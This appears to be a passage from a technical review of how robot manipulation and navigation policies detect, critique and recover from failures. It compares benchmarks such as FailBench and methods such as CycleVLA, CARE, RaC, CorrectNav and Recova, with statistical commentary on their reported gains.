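An accurate critique may not help the robot. Du and colleagues tried giving the policy critiques on one task, watering a plant with a spray bottle, after a first attempt ran out of time. They ran two new attempts from the same starting scene. In both, they gave the policy three of its earlier intents and told it that the first attempt had failed. In one, they also gave it the critic's assessment of those three actions, including the comment that the nozzle still faced away from the plant. The attempt with the critic's assessment succeeded. The one without it failed when the robot pulled the trigger with the bottle pointing the wrong way.

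One pair of attempts is almost no evidence that the critique caused the success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64% of the 11 attempts the researchers collected from this set of tasks. If each new attempt had the same 64% chance of success with or without a critique, a failure without one and a success with one would still occur together 23% of the time (0.36 × 0.64).

Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on four tasks with a real arm. Without advice, the robot succeeded in 30% of trials on its first attempt and in 47.5% within five attempts. With RoboFAC's advice on how to move, it succeeded in 61.25% within five attempts. The advice added about 14 percentage points, less than the 17.5 points gained from retrying alone. Advice about which steps to take raised success only to 50%, probably because most failures came from imprecise movements rather than bad plans.

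Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect on three tasks. A VLA completed 32 of 63 attempts by itself. The robot completed 47 when the ViFailback critic monitored the VLA and a separate controller moved the hand to the points the critic marked. They didn't test the same controller with uninformative marks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the critic's diagnosis.

### Accuracy across many robots

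Developers usually test a critic on data they collected themselves, with the same robot, cameras and definition of failure as in training. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides a broader test, with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 are failures, three-quarters of which happened naturally. For each attempt, the critic receives the instruction and a visual record and must decide whether the attempt succeeded.

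The comparison covered six general-purpose models, two models trained for robotics and five specialised failure detectors. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 77%, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 75% and GPT-4o at 69%. The specialised detectors scored between 50% and 63%, behind every general-purpose model except the smallest. GPT-6 Astra wasn't included, so 77% may not be the best that current models can do.

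Detectors did well when the result was obvious from which object had moved. They were less accurate on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated. On these tasks, no model scored above 60% in the main comparison, and the average was 52%. Later experiments with edited images raised the best score only to 65%. Four of the sources had also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact that the cameras miss, but none of the detectors used these recordings.

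In an informal check of one model, the researchers also read some of Gemma's written reasoning. It often mentioned the uncertain detail but still concluded that the attempt had succeeded. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table, and Gemma again answered "success". Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its answer was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464).

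Gemini's average score rose from 77.3% to 79.7% when it first marked the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, without being given the answer, and then judged a version cropped to that area. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

### Why specialised training might hurt

A specialised detector might do badly simply because it started from a weak model. To check this, Navasardyan and colleagues compared each one with the model from which its developers had trained it:

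| Specialised detector | Balanced accuracy before specialised training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| RoboReward-8B | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| ViFailback-8B | 67.5% | 58.7% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 50.6% | 50.3% |

All five scored lower after the training that was meant to improve them, although for Guardian and FailSense the difference is negligible.

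One likely cause is that some training sets contain far more failures than successes. RoboFAC's simulated data has 8,960 failed attempts and 1,160 successful ones, and ViFailback's data has a similar imbalance. The detectors trained on these datasets tended to answer "failure" whatever the video showed. On the real RoboFAC videos in FailBench, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures correctly but labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

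Its published accuracy on real videos was 80.6%, but 960 of the 1,204 attempts in that test had failed. At the rates measured in FailBench, its expected accuracy on such a mix is

(960/1204) × (30/30) + (244/1204) × (2/30) ≈ 81%.

So the same behaviour scores respectably on one test and close to guessing on the other. In ViFailback's own test, 89% of the attempts had failed, so its fine-tuned model's 98% accuracy at detecting failure is also less impressive than it appears.

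An excess of failures may be only part of the explanation. A detector can also learn patterns specific to one dataset, such as the traces left by editing demonstrations to turn them into failures. Guardian beat its starting model on the two FailBench datasets that its developers had released, but on the other 11 sources with both successes and failures, it scored 59.6%, compared with 63.9% for the starting model.

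Fine-tuning can also erode the general visual knowledge that helps a model interpret an unfamiliar kitchen. Duan and colleagues tried to prevent this in AHA by mixing ordinary image questions into the training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) penalized a 27-billion-parameter judge for departing too far from its original answers on some of the data.

The judge trained on 52,598 attempts from many sources. On a familiar type of robot, training raised its balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. On robots and laboratories not included in its robot training, its balanced accuracy was 79.4% before training and 78.2% after. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the training probably did little harm there, but it had no measurable benefit. A version without the penalty had a lower ROC-AUC in the new settings, 84.7% instead of 89.0%. This suggests the penalty helped, though Chen trained each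 version only once.

The probability of success that the judge gives each attempt also became less reliable. The average gap between these probabilities and the real success rates grew from about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot to 15 in the new settings. A person who reviews only the attempts with uncertain scores could therefore miss many of the judge's mistakes.

Gains in AgentRoboCritic and on the familiar robot in Chen's study suggest that specialised training can still be worthwhile when the critic will work with the robots and tasks it was trained on. For a new robot, it is safer to compare the specialised critic with its starting model on a sample of that robot's attempts.

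### Using a judge to select training data

One common use for a judge is to pick out a robot's successful attempts so that a policy can learn from them. The quality of the resulting dataset depends on the judge and on how often the robot succeeds. If a share p of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, the share of real successes in the selected set is

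pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. It accepts 27 successes and 14 failures, so 66% of the attempts it selects are successes. A judge that accepts 60% of successes and 40% of failures selects 18 successes and 28 failures, which lowers the share to 39%, compared with 30% without any selection. This weaker judge has a balanced accuracy of 60%, the same as the best result on assembly tasks in FailBench's main comparison.

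The problem gets worse when successes are rare. If only 10 of 100 attempts succeed, even the better judge selects 9 successes and 18 failures, so two-thirds of the training examples are failures. Good examples are therefore hardest to collect when a policy is struggling with a new task and needs them most.

Balanced accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a judge. In the test by Du and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra accepted 53% of successful actions and 7% of failed ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 85% and 31%. If those rates applied to whole attempts and 30% of attempts succeeded, 76% of the attempts GPT-6 Astra accepted would be real successes, compared with 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, even though Sol has the higher balanced accuracy. GPT-6 Astra would also reject nearly half of the successful attempts, which is acceptable if new attempts are easy to collect but wasteful if a person has to reset the scene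 each time.

The formula gives the number of failures in the selected set, but not what kind they are. A judge is most likely to accept near misses, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole, and many similar near misses can teach a policy to stop short every time. Collecting more data with the same judge doesn't solve this, because the judge keeps accepting the same mistake. A person who checks a random sample of the accepted attempts can directly estimate how many are real successes and see which failures the judge tends to miss.

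## Correcting an attempt in progress

A critique can change an attempt in progress even when the base policy is frozen. It can affect which action the robot picks, where the arm is when the robot tries again, the instruction the policy receives, or the motor commands themselves.

### Imagining the outcome before acting

Mistakes are easiest to correct before the robot makes them. In *Reflective Planning*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2025) built a planner that examines a picture of where its plan would lead before committing to it. In their simulated tasks, a robot had to assemble boards from interlocking pieces that fit only in a certain order. A vision-language model chose each step, such as picking up the yellow brick, and a scripted controller carried it out.

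Before each step, the model proposes an action and an image generator draws the expected result. The model then proposes the next action from that image, and the cycle repeats a set number of times. Finally, the model receives the goal, the current image, its plan and the last generated image, and chooses its action again. In one case, it first proposed picking up a purple brick, but the imagined result was hardly any closer to the goal, so it chose a yellow one.

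Most of the benefit came from using future images in training. A model trained without them completed 77.8% of the tasks, while a model trained with them completed 82.2% without generating any at test time. Generating them as well raised this to 82.4%, one extra success in 500 attempts, and lengthened each decision from 0.45 to 11.1 seconds. The gain was this small despite a slight advantage for the image generator, whose training data included a few examples from the test tasks.

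Success reached 85.4% when a perfect simulator replaced the generator, so better pictures might help. But after an earlier round of training, the model had done slightly worse when it imagined outcomes with either the generator or the simulator than when it didn't imagine them at all.

In the bowl task, a planner like this might avoid shutting the drawer too early, because a picture of a shut drawer with the bowl still on the counter is clearly wrong. It is less likely to prevent the slip, because a poor grip on the rim looks much like a good one, and a generator trained mostly on successful lifts may show the bowl safely in the air even when the grip is poor.

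Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting VLA*, do without pictures. Their VLA predicts only how far along the task is and how the hand will move next. A much smaller network receives these predictions and the arm's current state, and adjusts each action:

a = a_base + λ · a_res.

Here a_base is the frozen policy's action, a_res is the adjustment, and λ scales the adjustment down. The small network learns by trial and error in simulation before deployment. It receives reward for completing the task and, mainly in the early stages, for moving the hand in the direction the VLA predicted.

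On four simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded in 72% of attempts. Learning to make the predictions raised this to 82%, and the adjustments raised it to 86%, or eight more successes in 200 attempts. The average length of successful attempts also fell from 187 steps to 157. On a real arm, success rose from 57% to 71%, but that test left out the adjustments, so it is evidence for the extra training and not for correction during an attempt.

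Small adjustments are better suited to a peg slightly out of line with its hole than to a dropped bowl. The small network receives no camera images, so its only information about the bowl comes from the VLA's predictions. If the VLA still predicts a smooth movement to the drawer, the network has largely learned to help the empty hand get there.

### Going back and trying again

After a bad grasp, the robot can backtrack, which means returning the arm to an earlier, safer position before trying again. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, built a system that does this in four steps:

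1. **Estimate progress.** A language model splits the task into subtasks, such as moving to the bowl, closing the gripper and moving to the drawer. Along with each action, the VLA outputs its progress through the current subtask, from 0 to 1, and a signal for when the subtask is over. It learned to do so from demonstrations split in the same way.
2. **Predict failure.** When progress reaches 0.9, a general-purpose vision-language model looks through a front camera and a wrist camera and decides whether the robot should continue. Many failures happen between subtasks, and a badly placed gripper is often visible by this point.
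3. **Back up.** If the model expects a failure, it names the subtask to return to. The arm replays its recorded movements in reverse until it reaches the start of that subtask.
4. **Choose a new action.** The VLA generates eight possible action chunks, and the robot carries out the one that is closest, on average, to all the others.

The fourth step is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation. For N candidates, the system picks the a_i with the lowest value of

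L(a_i) = (1/N) Σ_j d(a_i, a_j),

where d is the distance between the hand paths that two candidates would produce. The reasoning is that a policy trained on successful demonstrations should agree with itself more often when it is right, so an outlier is probably a mistake.

Suppose five candidates would grip the bowl's rim at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 cm from some point. Their average distances to all five are 3.2, 2.6, 2.4, 2.8 and 5.8 cm, so the robot grips at 2 cm, where the average is lowest. Choosing one candidate is safer than averaging them, because averaging a grasp on the left rim with one on the right would make the gripper close on the middle of the bowl. But if most candidates reach for where the bowl stood before it fell, the robot will too.

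Ma and colleagues tested variations of the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, using a VLA based on the open model OpenVLA:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No correction | 89.3% |
| Back up, then use a random candidate | 92.5% |
| Back up, then use the candidate closest to the others (the full system) | 95.3% |
| Use the closest candidate at every subtask, with no failure prediction | 96.9% |
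| Count the attempt as failed whenever the model predicts failure | 79.7% |

Backing up and retrying accounts for 3.2 of the six points gained, and the choice of candidate for the other 2.8. The best result, in the fourth row, came from choosing actions carefully all the time, which fits poorly with the idea that a robot gains by recognising its own failures. That version took about 2.2 times as long to run as the full system, so failure prediction mainly saves time.

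The last row gives a rough measure of false alarms. The success rate was 9.6 points lower when attempts were ended at each predicted failure than when there was no correction, so the model must have predicted failure in about one in nine of the attempts that would have succeeded. Most of these false alarms probably did little harm in the full system, because the robot could repeat the subtask.

With π0.5, a stronger VLA, the success rate rose from 96.9% to 98.5% on the standard tasks and from 65.0% to 86.0% on versions with changes such as new camera angles, lighting and layouts. The model with correction had also received extra training on subtasks, which may explain part of the 21-point gain. A fairer test on a real arm ran the same trained policy with and without correction, and successes rose from 36 to 41 out of 45 trials.

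On one graphics processor, correction added 68 seconds (46%) to the 148 seconds that a simulated task took on average. On a faster one, it added 32 seconds (72%) to 45. Ma and colleagues put the overhead at about 30%, but that is roughly correction's share of the total time, including correction, on the slower processor. The vision-language model's prompt also includes advice on the kinds of object in the tests, for example that gripping a bowl by its rim is acceptable. Other objects might need their own advice.

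Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack, which backs the arm up after an alarm, is simpler because it leaves the VLA unchanged and needs no second large model. The arm typically retreats for 50 steps or more before the policy takes over again. The controller reverses the movements the arm actually made rather than the ones the policy commanded. If the counter had blocked a downward command, for instance, reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened. The gripper's commands also run in reverse, so backing up past a grasp opens the fingers.

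On LIBERO's ten long tasks, this raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for the small policy SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The predictor adds less than 1% to each policy's size, and time spent backing up counted toward the same limit that applied without correction. On shorter tasks, where the policies failed less often, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. Poorly chosen settings can lower success: with a lower alarm threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5 did 1.9 points worse than without correction.

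CycleVLA produced a larger gain with π0.5 on the same long tasks, from 92.4% to 97.6%. However, CycleVLA included extra training, while Landeg and Tambe gave their policies twice the usual time both with and without correction, so the two results don't show whether predicting failures by subtask is worth the added complexity.

### What moving back leaves in place

Moving the arm back along its path doesn't undo its effects on objects. After dropping a bowl, the robot can return its hand to where the grasp began, but the bowl still lies on its side somewhere else. The retry works only if the policy can already pick up a bowl in that position. If the robot has pushed a drawer shut, backing away leaves it shut because the hand isn't holding it. Water from a spilled glass stays on the counter, and the arm may knock over something else as it retreats.

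Even returning the arm to an earlier state is slow and inexact. In a second simulator, Landeg and Tambe found that physically retracing the arm's path raised success by 2.8 points, while instantly restoring its earlier state, which only a simulator can do, raised it by 5.7.

The system in *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting displaced objects back. After a disruption, it uses edited camera images to predict how the frozen policy would have continued from the last good moment. It then tests, again by prediction, which of the displaced objects would alter that continuation. A motion planner, separate from the VLA, puts only those objects back and returns the arm to the predicted path.

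The team disrupted LIBERO's long tasks by knocking the arm, spoiling grasps, and moving or tipping objects. The system raised π0.5's average success rate from 43.5% to 88.2%, or to 81.9% when adjusted for how reliably the arm could do the restoring itself. For tipped objects, success rose from 28.0% to 86.3%. On a real arm, the system added 8 to 17 successes per 20 trials, depending on the disruption.

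These are the largest gains of any method here, but the researchers caused the disruptions, and the policy would often have succeeded without them. A robot that drops a bowl because it grips badly may grip badly again once the bowl is back in place. The planner must also be able to grasp the fallen bowl, and the system asks for help when it can't. Returning an object to its old position also doesn't repair a broken bowl or refill an empty glass.

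### Issuing a specific correction

After a bad grip, the robot needs to try something different. *Phoenix* (Xia, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to turn a verbal reflection on the failure into a coarse motion instruction, such as which way to move the arm. A policy trained to take such instructions as input then combines the instruction with camera images to compute the precise movement.

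*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the robot choose from corrections written in advance. A language model divides the task into stages once, at the start. For each stage, it writes a normal instruction, some small adjustments, and instructions for redoing the stage. When the gripper closes or opens, a monitor locates the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions and checks conditions such as whether the gripper lines up with the object. It then selects an instruction, and the same VLA carries it out.

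The monitor takes 0.24 seconds per check, compared with 3.40 seconds for one based on GPT-4.1, and was more accurate (93.8% against 71.4%). In the bowl task, it would detect that the bowl had not risen with the hand and prompt the VLA to pick it up again, repeating this up to a limit before moving on to the drawer.

The VLA's training includes demonstrations of the corrections. To separate the effect of this training from that of the instructions, Xiao and colleagues tried each alone on five simulated tasks with two policies:

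| Version | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Corrective instructions only | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrective training only | 40.8% | 20.8% |
| Both | 54.8% | 31.6% |

For π0, the instructions added 4.2 points when the policy had not been trained to follow them and 14 points when it had. On a real two-armed robot, the complete system raised π0's success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%, though this gain includes the benefit of the training.

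The team created FSR-Bench to test recovery directly, so every trial begins after something has gone wrong. The benchmark has 21 easy scenarios, such as a missed grasp, which usually need a single fix, and 15 hard ones, such as an object that has tipped over or fallen. A trial succeeds if the robot reaches a specified recovery state, such as holding the object again, even if it doesn't finish the task. All the policies received the same corrective training, so the comparison measures the effect of issuing corrections during the attempt.

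CARE's instructions raised π0's recovery from 38.8% to 57.2% in the easy scenarios and from 15.8% to 21.2% in the hard ones. More than half of the gain in the easy scenarios came from one of the five tasks, lifting a pot, where recovery rose from 30% to 78%. Two other policies reached only 6.0% and 10.8% in the hard scenarios. The tipped bowl belongs among the hard scenarios, so even the best policy would probably fail to recover it most of the time.

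### Whether a VLA obeys a correction

A fixed list can't cover every mishap, so a robot would be more useful if it could follow any correction a critic wrote. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with five VLAs on simulated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched a video of each failed attempt and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers then reran the attempt from the same starting scene in three ways: with new random noise and no advice, with the correction added to the instruction, and with a correction that gave the opposite advice.

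| Policies | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs (390 failures) | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The plain retry had an advantage, because the corrected runs reused the random noise from the failed attempt. The comparison between right and wrong advice doesn't have this problem, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the five VLAs. Poor advice is unlikely to be the main reason for this, since 44 of the 50 corrections the researchers checked by hand matched the actual failure.

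Advice during an attempt didn't help either. When a smaller vision-language model gave corrections only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one point. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success fell by 13 points for the general VLAs and 17 for the other two.

Park and colleagues suspected the training data, which usually pairs a whole demonstration with a single sentence. A policy can learn from such pairs which task a sentence refers to without learning how words relate to particular movements. They therefore trained the same five VLAs on sentences that described each part of a demonstration. In about 84% of cases, the arm then moved further in the requested direction when given the correction than when given its reverse. The figure was 53% for VLAs given the same amount of training on the original sentences.

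Obeying a correction didn't reliably lead to success, however. The retrained VLAs recovered from 12.1% of failures when given a correction and 14.4% when they simply retried. They also didn't follow kinds of instruction that were rare in the new training data. When told which end of a carrot to grasp, they chose the correct end no more often than chance.

A correction such as "move down" gives a direction but leaves the policy to judge how far and when. Kwon and colleagues tested a system that avoids this problem by using one-sentence corrections to adjust the robot's movements directly, so the VLA doesn't have to understand the sentence. In simulation, these corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. When the task was to put a black bowl in the top drawer, the robot kept getting stuck at the drawer. Moving the arm further down during the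 first half-second recovered 9 of 10 failures. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare this with a plain retry, so some of these attempts might have succeeded anyway.

The person writes the correction after watching a failure, and the robot applies it at the same moment in later attempts, so the correction works best when the robot repeats the mistake at that moment. In a task with a mug and a microwave, applying one correction to all 50 attempts fixed 5 of the 9 that had failed but spoiled 8 of the 41 that had succeeded.

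A robot that corrects itself would also have to write the corrective sentence. GPT-5 mini wrote the same kind of correction from the same videos, but it recovered none of the failures in up to ten tries. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model alone would solve this, because GPT-6 Astra also gets heights, angles and timing wrong when it controls a robot directly. A person can judge the miss better, but writing each correction took 40 to 80 seconds in the real-robot tests. If the bowl slips at a different moment each time, each slip may need a new correction.

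## Training on mistakes and their corrections

Policies usually learn to correct mistakes by imitation. The training data must include examples that begin in a failed state, such as a bowl lying on its side, and show the actions needed to recover from it. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used set of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes.

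Training on corrections requires the right action for each failed state. A person can demonstrate it, either after staging a failure or by taking over from a robot that is about to fail. In simulation, a planner or a program can search for an action that works. Learned models can also propose corrections and predict their results without anyone trying them out.

### Separating the error from the recovery

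Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy every recorded action. Suppose a recording lasts 100 steps. In the first 60, the robot grips a bowl badly and drops it, and in the last 40, a person steers the arm to pick the bowl up and put it in the drawer. A policy trained on the whole recording learns to pick up a fallen bowl, but it also learns the grip that dropped it. Keeping only successful attempts doesn't solve this, because this attempt ended in success and would be kept.

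The remedy is to give each step a weight m_t and train the policy to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t log π_θ(a_t | o_t).

Here o_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the recorded action, and π_θ(a_t | o_t) is the probability the policy gives to that action. If m_t is 0 for the first 60 steps and 1 for the last 40, the policy is not trained to reproduce the bad grip. Many robot policies use a different measure of error for continuous movements, but the weights work the same way.

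Setting the weights requires knowing where the error ends and the recovery begins. A human takeover marks this point automatically. Hu and colleagues keep the robot's own actions only from attempts it completed without help. From attempts where a person intervened, they keep only the steps the person controlled. This discards some good steps from before the error, but ordinary demonstrations already cover those well.

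Even successful robot actions may not be worth copying, because a successful attempt can still contain clumsy movements. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) added such actions to the human data for a simulated task, placing a square nut on a peg, and the success rate fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval: 0.2 to 6.5). The effect was small and measured on one task, and other systems improve while training on their own successes. *Mulligan* also uses failed attempts, but only to train a value function that chooses among the policy's proposed actions.

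### Staged errors and human takeovers

Staging errors is convenient because an operator can tip a bowl over and demonstrate how to pick it up as many times as necessary, without waiting for the robot to make the mistake. However, Hu and colleagues argue that staged failures may not resemble the policy's own. For example, the operator might always tip the bowl towards the robot, while the policy always knocks it away. DAgger's more favourable error bound also depends on the expert labelling states that the learner itself reaches.

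In HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy and takes over when it goes wrong. RaC adds two rules. The person must return the robot to a familiar position before completing the current step, and the attempt ends as soon as the intervention is over. Returning to a familiar position is usually easier to learn than finishing the step, because many positions are acceptable. Ending the attempt lets the person spend their time on mistakes the policy makes by itself, since any later steps would start from a scene the person had helped create.

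A policy that can return to a good position gets more chances to succeed. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and after a failed try the robot gets back to a good position with probability r. Its chance of success within n tries is

p[1 + (1 − p)r + … + ((1 − p)r)ⁿ⁻¹].

A robot that has a 50% chance of success on each try and gets up to three tries will succeed 87.5% of the time if it can always return to a position to try again after a failure, and about 66% of the time if it can return only half the time. These figures assume that the tries are independent, so a policy that repeats the same bad grip will gain less.

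RaC hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, but it used different equipment, so the comparisons within the study are more informative. With the same amount of human-controlled data, RaC outperformed HG-DAgger on all three real tasks, so the gain came from how people intervened rather than how much data they provided. On the shirt task, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as training on full demonstrations. That comparison is less controlled, because RaC also trained on attempts that the policy completed unaided, which didn't count towards the data limit.

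Hu and colleagues also found that success rates rose with the number of recoveries in successful attempts. This doesn't show that the recoveries raised the success rates, because the policies came from successive training rounds, and those that recovered more had also trained on more data of every kind.

A correction starts after the mistake, so it doesn't teach the robot to avoid the mistake. If the robot drops a bowl on the way to the drawer, the operator demonstrates picking it up, but the robot also needs to learn to carry it securely. In such cases, Ankile and colleagues have the operator finish the correction, reset the scene and demonstrate the whole task from the same start. Each extra demonstration uses one of the round's 50 episodes.

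On a task of putting a pen in a holder, the policy succeeded 38% of the time after one round with these demonstrations and 14% without them. After two rounds, the figures were 47% and 48%. The demonstrations therefore seem to help most at the beginning, when the policy has learned little about how to do the task from a difficult start.

Ankile and colleagues also choose where the robot starts each practice attempt. In one example, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It must have failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and 1% elsewhere. An operator would expect about 7 failures in 50 attempts from evenly spread positions, and about 27 if all 50 began in the difficult quarter. Their method starts some attempts from positions where the policy has just failed and the rest from the positions farthest from any it has tried.

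With the same number of supervised episodes, the full method scored 34, 10 and 16 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger on three real-world tasks. These gains reflect the combined effect of the choice of starting positions, the extra demonstrations and the value function. The team tested the choice of positions by itself in simulation, where it also outperformed sampling positions evenly.

According to 机器之心's *迈向Physical RSI第一步，具身智能系统RoboCoach如何高效主动纠错？* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, RoboCoach uses a learned video simulator to find the part of a long task where the policy stalls. A person then demonstrates only that part. Over three rounds of 50 demonstrations, success on one real arm rose from 13.3% to 75.0%. On all four platforms in the study, targeted demonstrations helped more than the same number spread evenly.

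### Corrections from a route planner

It is easier to generate corrections automatically for navigation than for handling objects. A robot that takes a wrong turn can usually walk back, and a simulator contains the route it should have taken. Yu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectNav*, used this to train a VLA that follows written directions through buildings using a single camera. The model first learned from 2.1 million steps along correct routes, and then went through a repeating loop:

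1. The model follows the directions for its training routes by itself. Although it has already trained on these routes, it still goes wrong on some of them.
2. A program finds the point where the robot left the correct route.
3. A planner computes a path from that point to the next waypoint and on to the destination. A vision-language model also describes landmarks in three images from around that point, and writes questions and answers about details such as the colours and positions of objects.
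4. The model trains on a random half of the corrective paths and the matching visual data. It also trains on some of the original routes, half as many as the corrective paths, to keep its behaviour stable.
5. The improved model runs on the training routes again and makes new mistakes, which supply the next round of corrections.

To find the error, the program measures the distance from each of the robot's positions M_i to the nearest point x on the correct route:

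h_i = min_x ‖M_i − x‖.

The error begins at the first position where the distance h_i exceeds a threshold S. If S were 1 metre and the distances were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1 metres, the error would begin at the third position. The model learns only from the actions after this point. The earlier images remain part of its input, so it can learn to recognise that it has gone the wrong way without learning to go that way.

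This rule is simple, but distance is an imperfect sign of error. The rule would count a harmless detour as a mistake, and it would fail to detect the mistake if a robot stayed on the route but stopped too early.

After the first round, the model succeeded on 63.0% of routes in R2R-CE and 63.1% in RxR-CE, two benchmarks set in simulated buildings that it hadn't seen. After the third, it reached 65.1% and 69.3%. Performance fell in the fourth round, so Yu and colleagues stopped. They chose the stopping point using the same benchmarks they report, so the final figures may be slightly too high.

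No one supplied corrections during the loop, and each round took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. But people had already written the directions for the training routes. The method also needs a correct route to measure against, and a robot arm that has dropped a bowl has no equivalent reference for how to recover.

The final model beat the best earlier VLA by 8.2 and 16.4 points, but the two models differ in more than their correction training. In a closer test, removing the corrective paths from the first round lowered success by 3.8 points on R2R-CE and 2.4 on RxR-CE, while removing the visual descriptions and questions lowered it by 2.9 and 2.1. Both kinds of data seem useful, but removing either also left the model with less to train on. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the loop with an equal amount of extra training on the original routes, so part of the gain may come from training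 for longer.

### Practice in a digital twin

A robot learning to handle objects can make its mistakes in a digital twin, a simulated copy of its real workspace. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to build the twin from camera images and recordings of the robot. The agent adjusts the objects' positions and contact properties until a movement replayed in the twin matches the real camera images.

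The agent then attempts the task in the twin. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the problem, names a correction such as "push the stuck ring down", and develops a program to carry it out. Successful attempts at the task train one policy, and successful recoveries train another. The agent developed 25 recovery skills for four tasks this way, without risk to real objects.

On the real robot, a vision-language model checks for trouble every 10 seconds while the task policy runs. If something needs correcting and the recovery policy has learned a suitable skill, that policy gets up to 50 seconds to fix it. The vision-language model then decides whether the task can resume. If the recovery fails, or the robot has no suitable skill, a person demonstrates the correction. If the task policy has merely stalled, the person finishes the task.

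Recova leaves the whole failed attempt out of the training data, so it doesn't need to find the exact moment of the error. Recoveries are recorded separately, starting after the failure. The task policy trains on its own successes and human demonstrations, and the recovery policy trains on human corrections and its own verified recoveries. The vision-language model classifies attempts as successes or failures, so a failure it misclassifies can enter the training data unless an operator discards the attempt.

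Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials of each real task with each version of the system, and an operator judged the results:

| Version | Pencil box | Stack rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After retraining | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| With recovery skills as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

The rise from 23.8% to 77.5% came from retraining the task policy on successful attempts and human demonstrations from the real robots, not from practising failures in the twin. The study didn't compare this policy with one trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether collecting demonstrations around failures made them more valuable.

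Enabling the recovery skills added 8 successes in 80 trials. Success rose on all four tasks, but the overall difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could account for some of it. The experiment also didn't test a version that only reset the arm and tried again, which would have shown how much the specific recoveries contributed.

Liu and colleagues don't report the total hours of human work. When the task was drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session, one person supervised four robots, and human control took up 11% of the combined robot time, or about 6 minutes, though the person had to be available throughout.

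The system also did well in simulation, where it used recovery programs instead of a learned recovery policy. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of household tasks with altered layouts and instructions, its success rate averaged 78.8%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier system. On a second benchmark, MolmoSpaces, it averaged 64.9%, compared with 38.0%. However, the recovery program could take over after the task policy ran out of time, and any task it then completed counted as a success. Liu and colleagues also took the other systems' scores from earlier publications, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of recovery either.

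### Repairs proposed by learned models

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, a method that generates corrections without a person, a planner or a simulated copy of the scene. It uses a value function and a dynamics model, which predicts what the scene will look like after an action. The policy and both models first learn from about a million video samples of people handling objects.

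Human video contains few robot mistakes, so the dynamics model and value function also learn from about 400 attempts that the robot makes by itself in three hours. The policy then learns each task from 25 human demonstrations. After that, it goes through two rounds of 20 attempts per task. For the states in each failed attempt, the system looks for a repair:

1. It searches the successful attempts for a similar moment, with about the same progress and a similar view. If it finds no close match, it proposes no repair.
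2. The policy generates several action chunks for the failed state, each steered to a different degree towards what it would do in the successful one.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each chunk, and the value function scores it.
4. The highest-scoring chunk replaces the robot's original actions in the training data.

In symbols, for a failed state o and candidates a₁ to a_N, the repair is

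a* = argmax_n V(f(o, a_n)),

where f is the dynamics model and V is the value function. The recording of the failed state stays in the training data, but the action attached to it changes. If the gripper closed too high on the rim, for instance, the new example would show the same view of the bowl with a movement that first goes lower.

The repaired example also gets a label based on how much predicted progress improves, as do successful attempts. The policy trains with these labels and is then given the label for good actions when it runs, a method borrowed from learning from scores.

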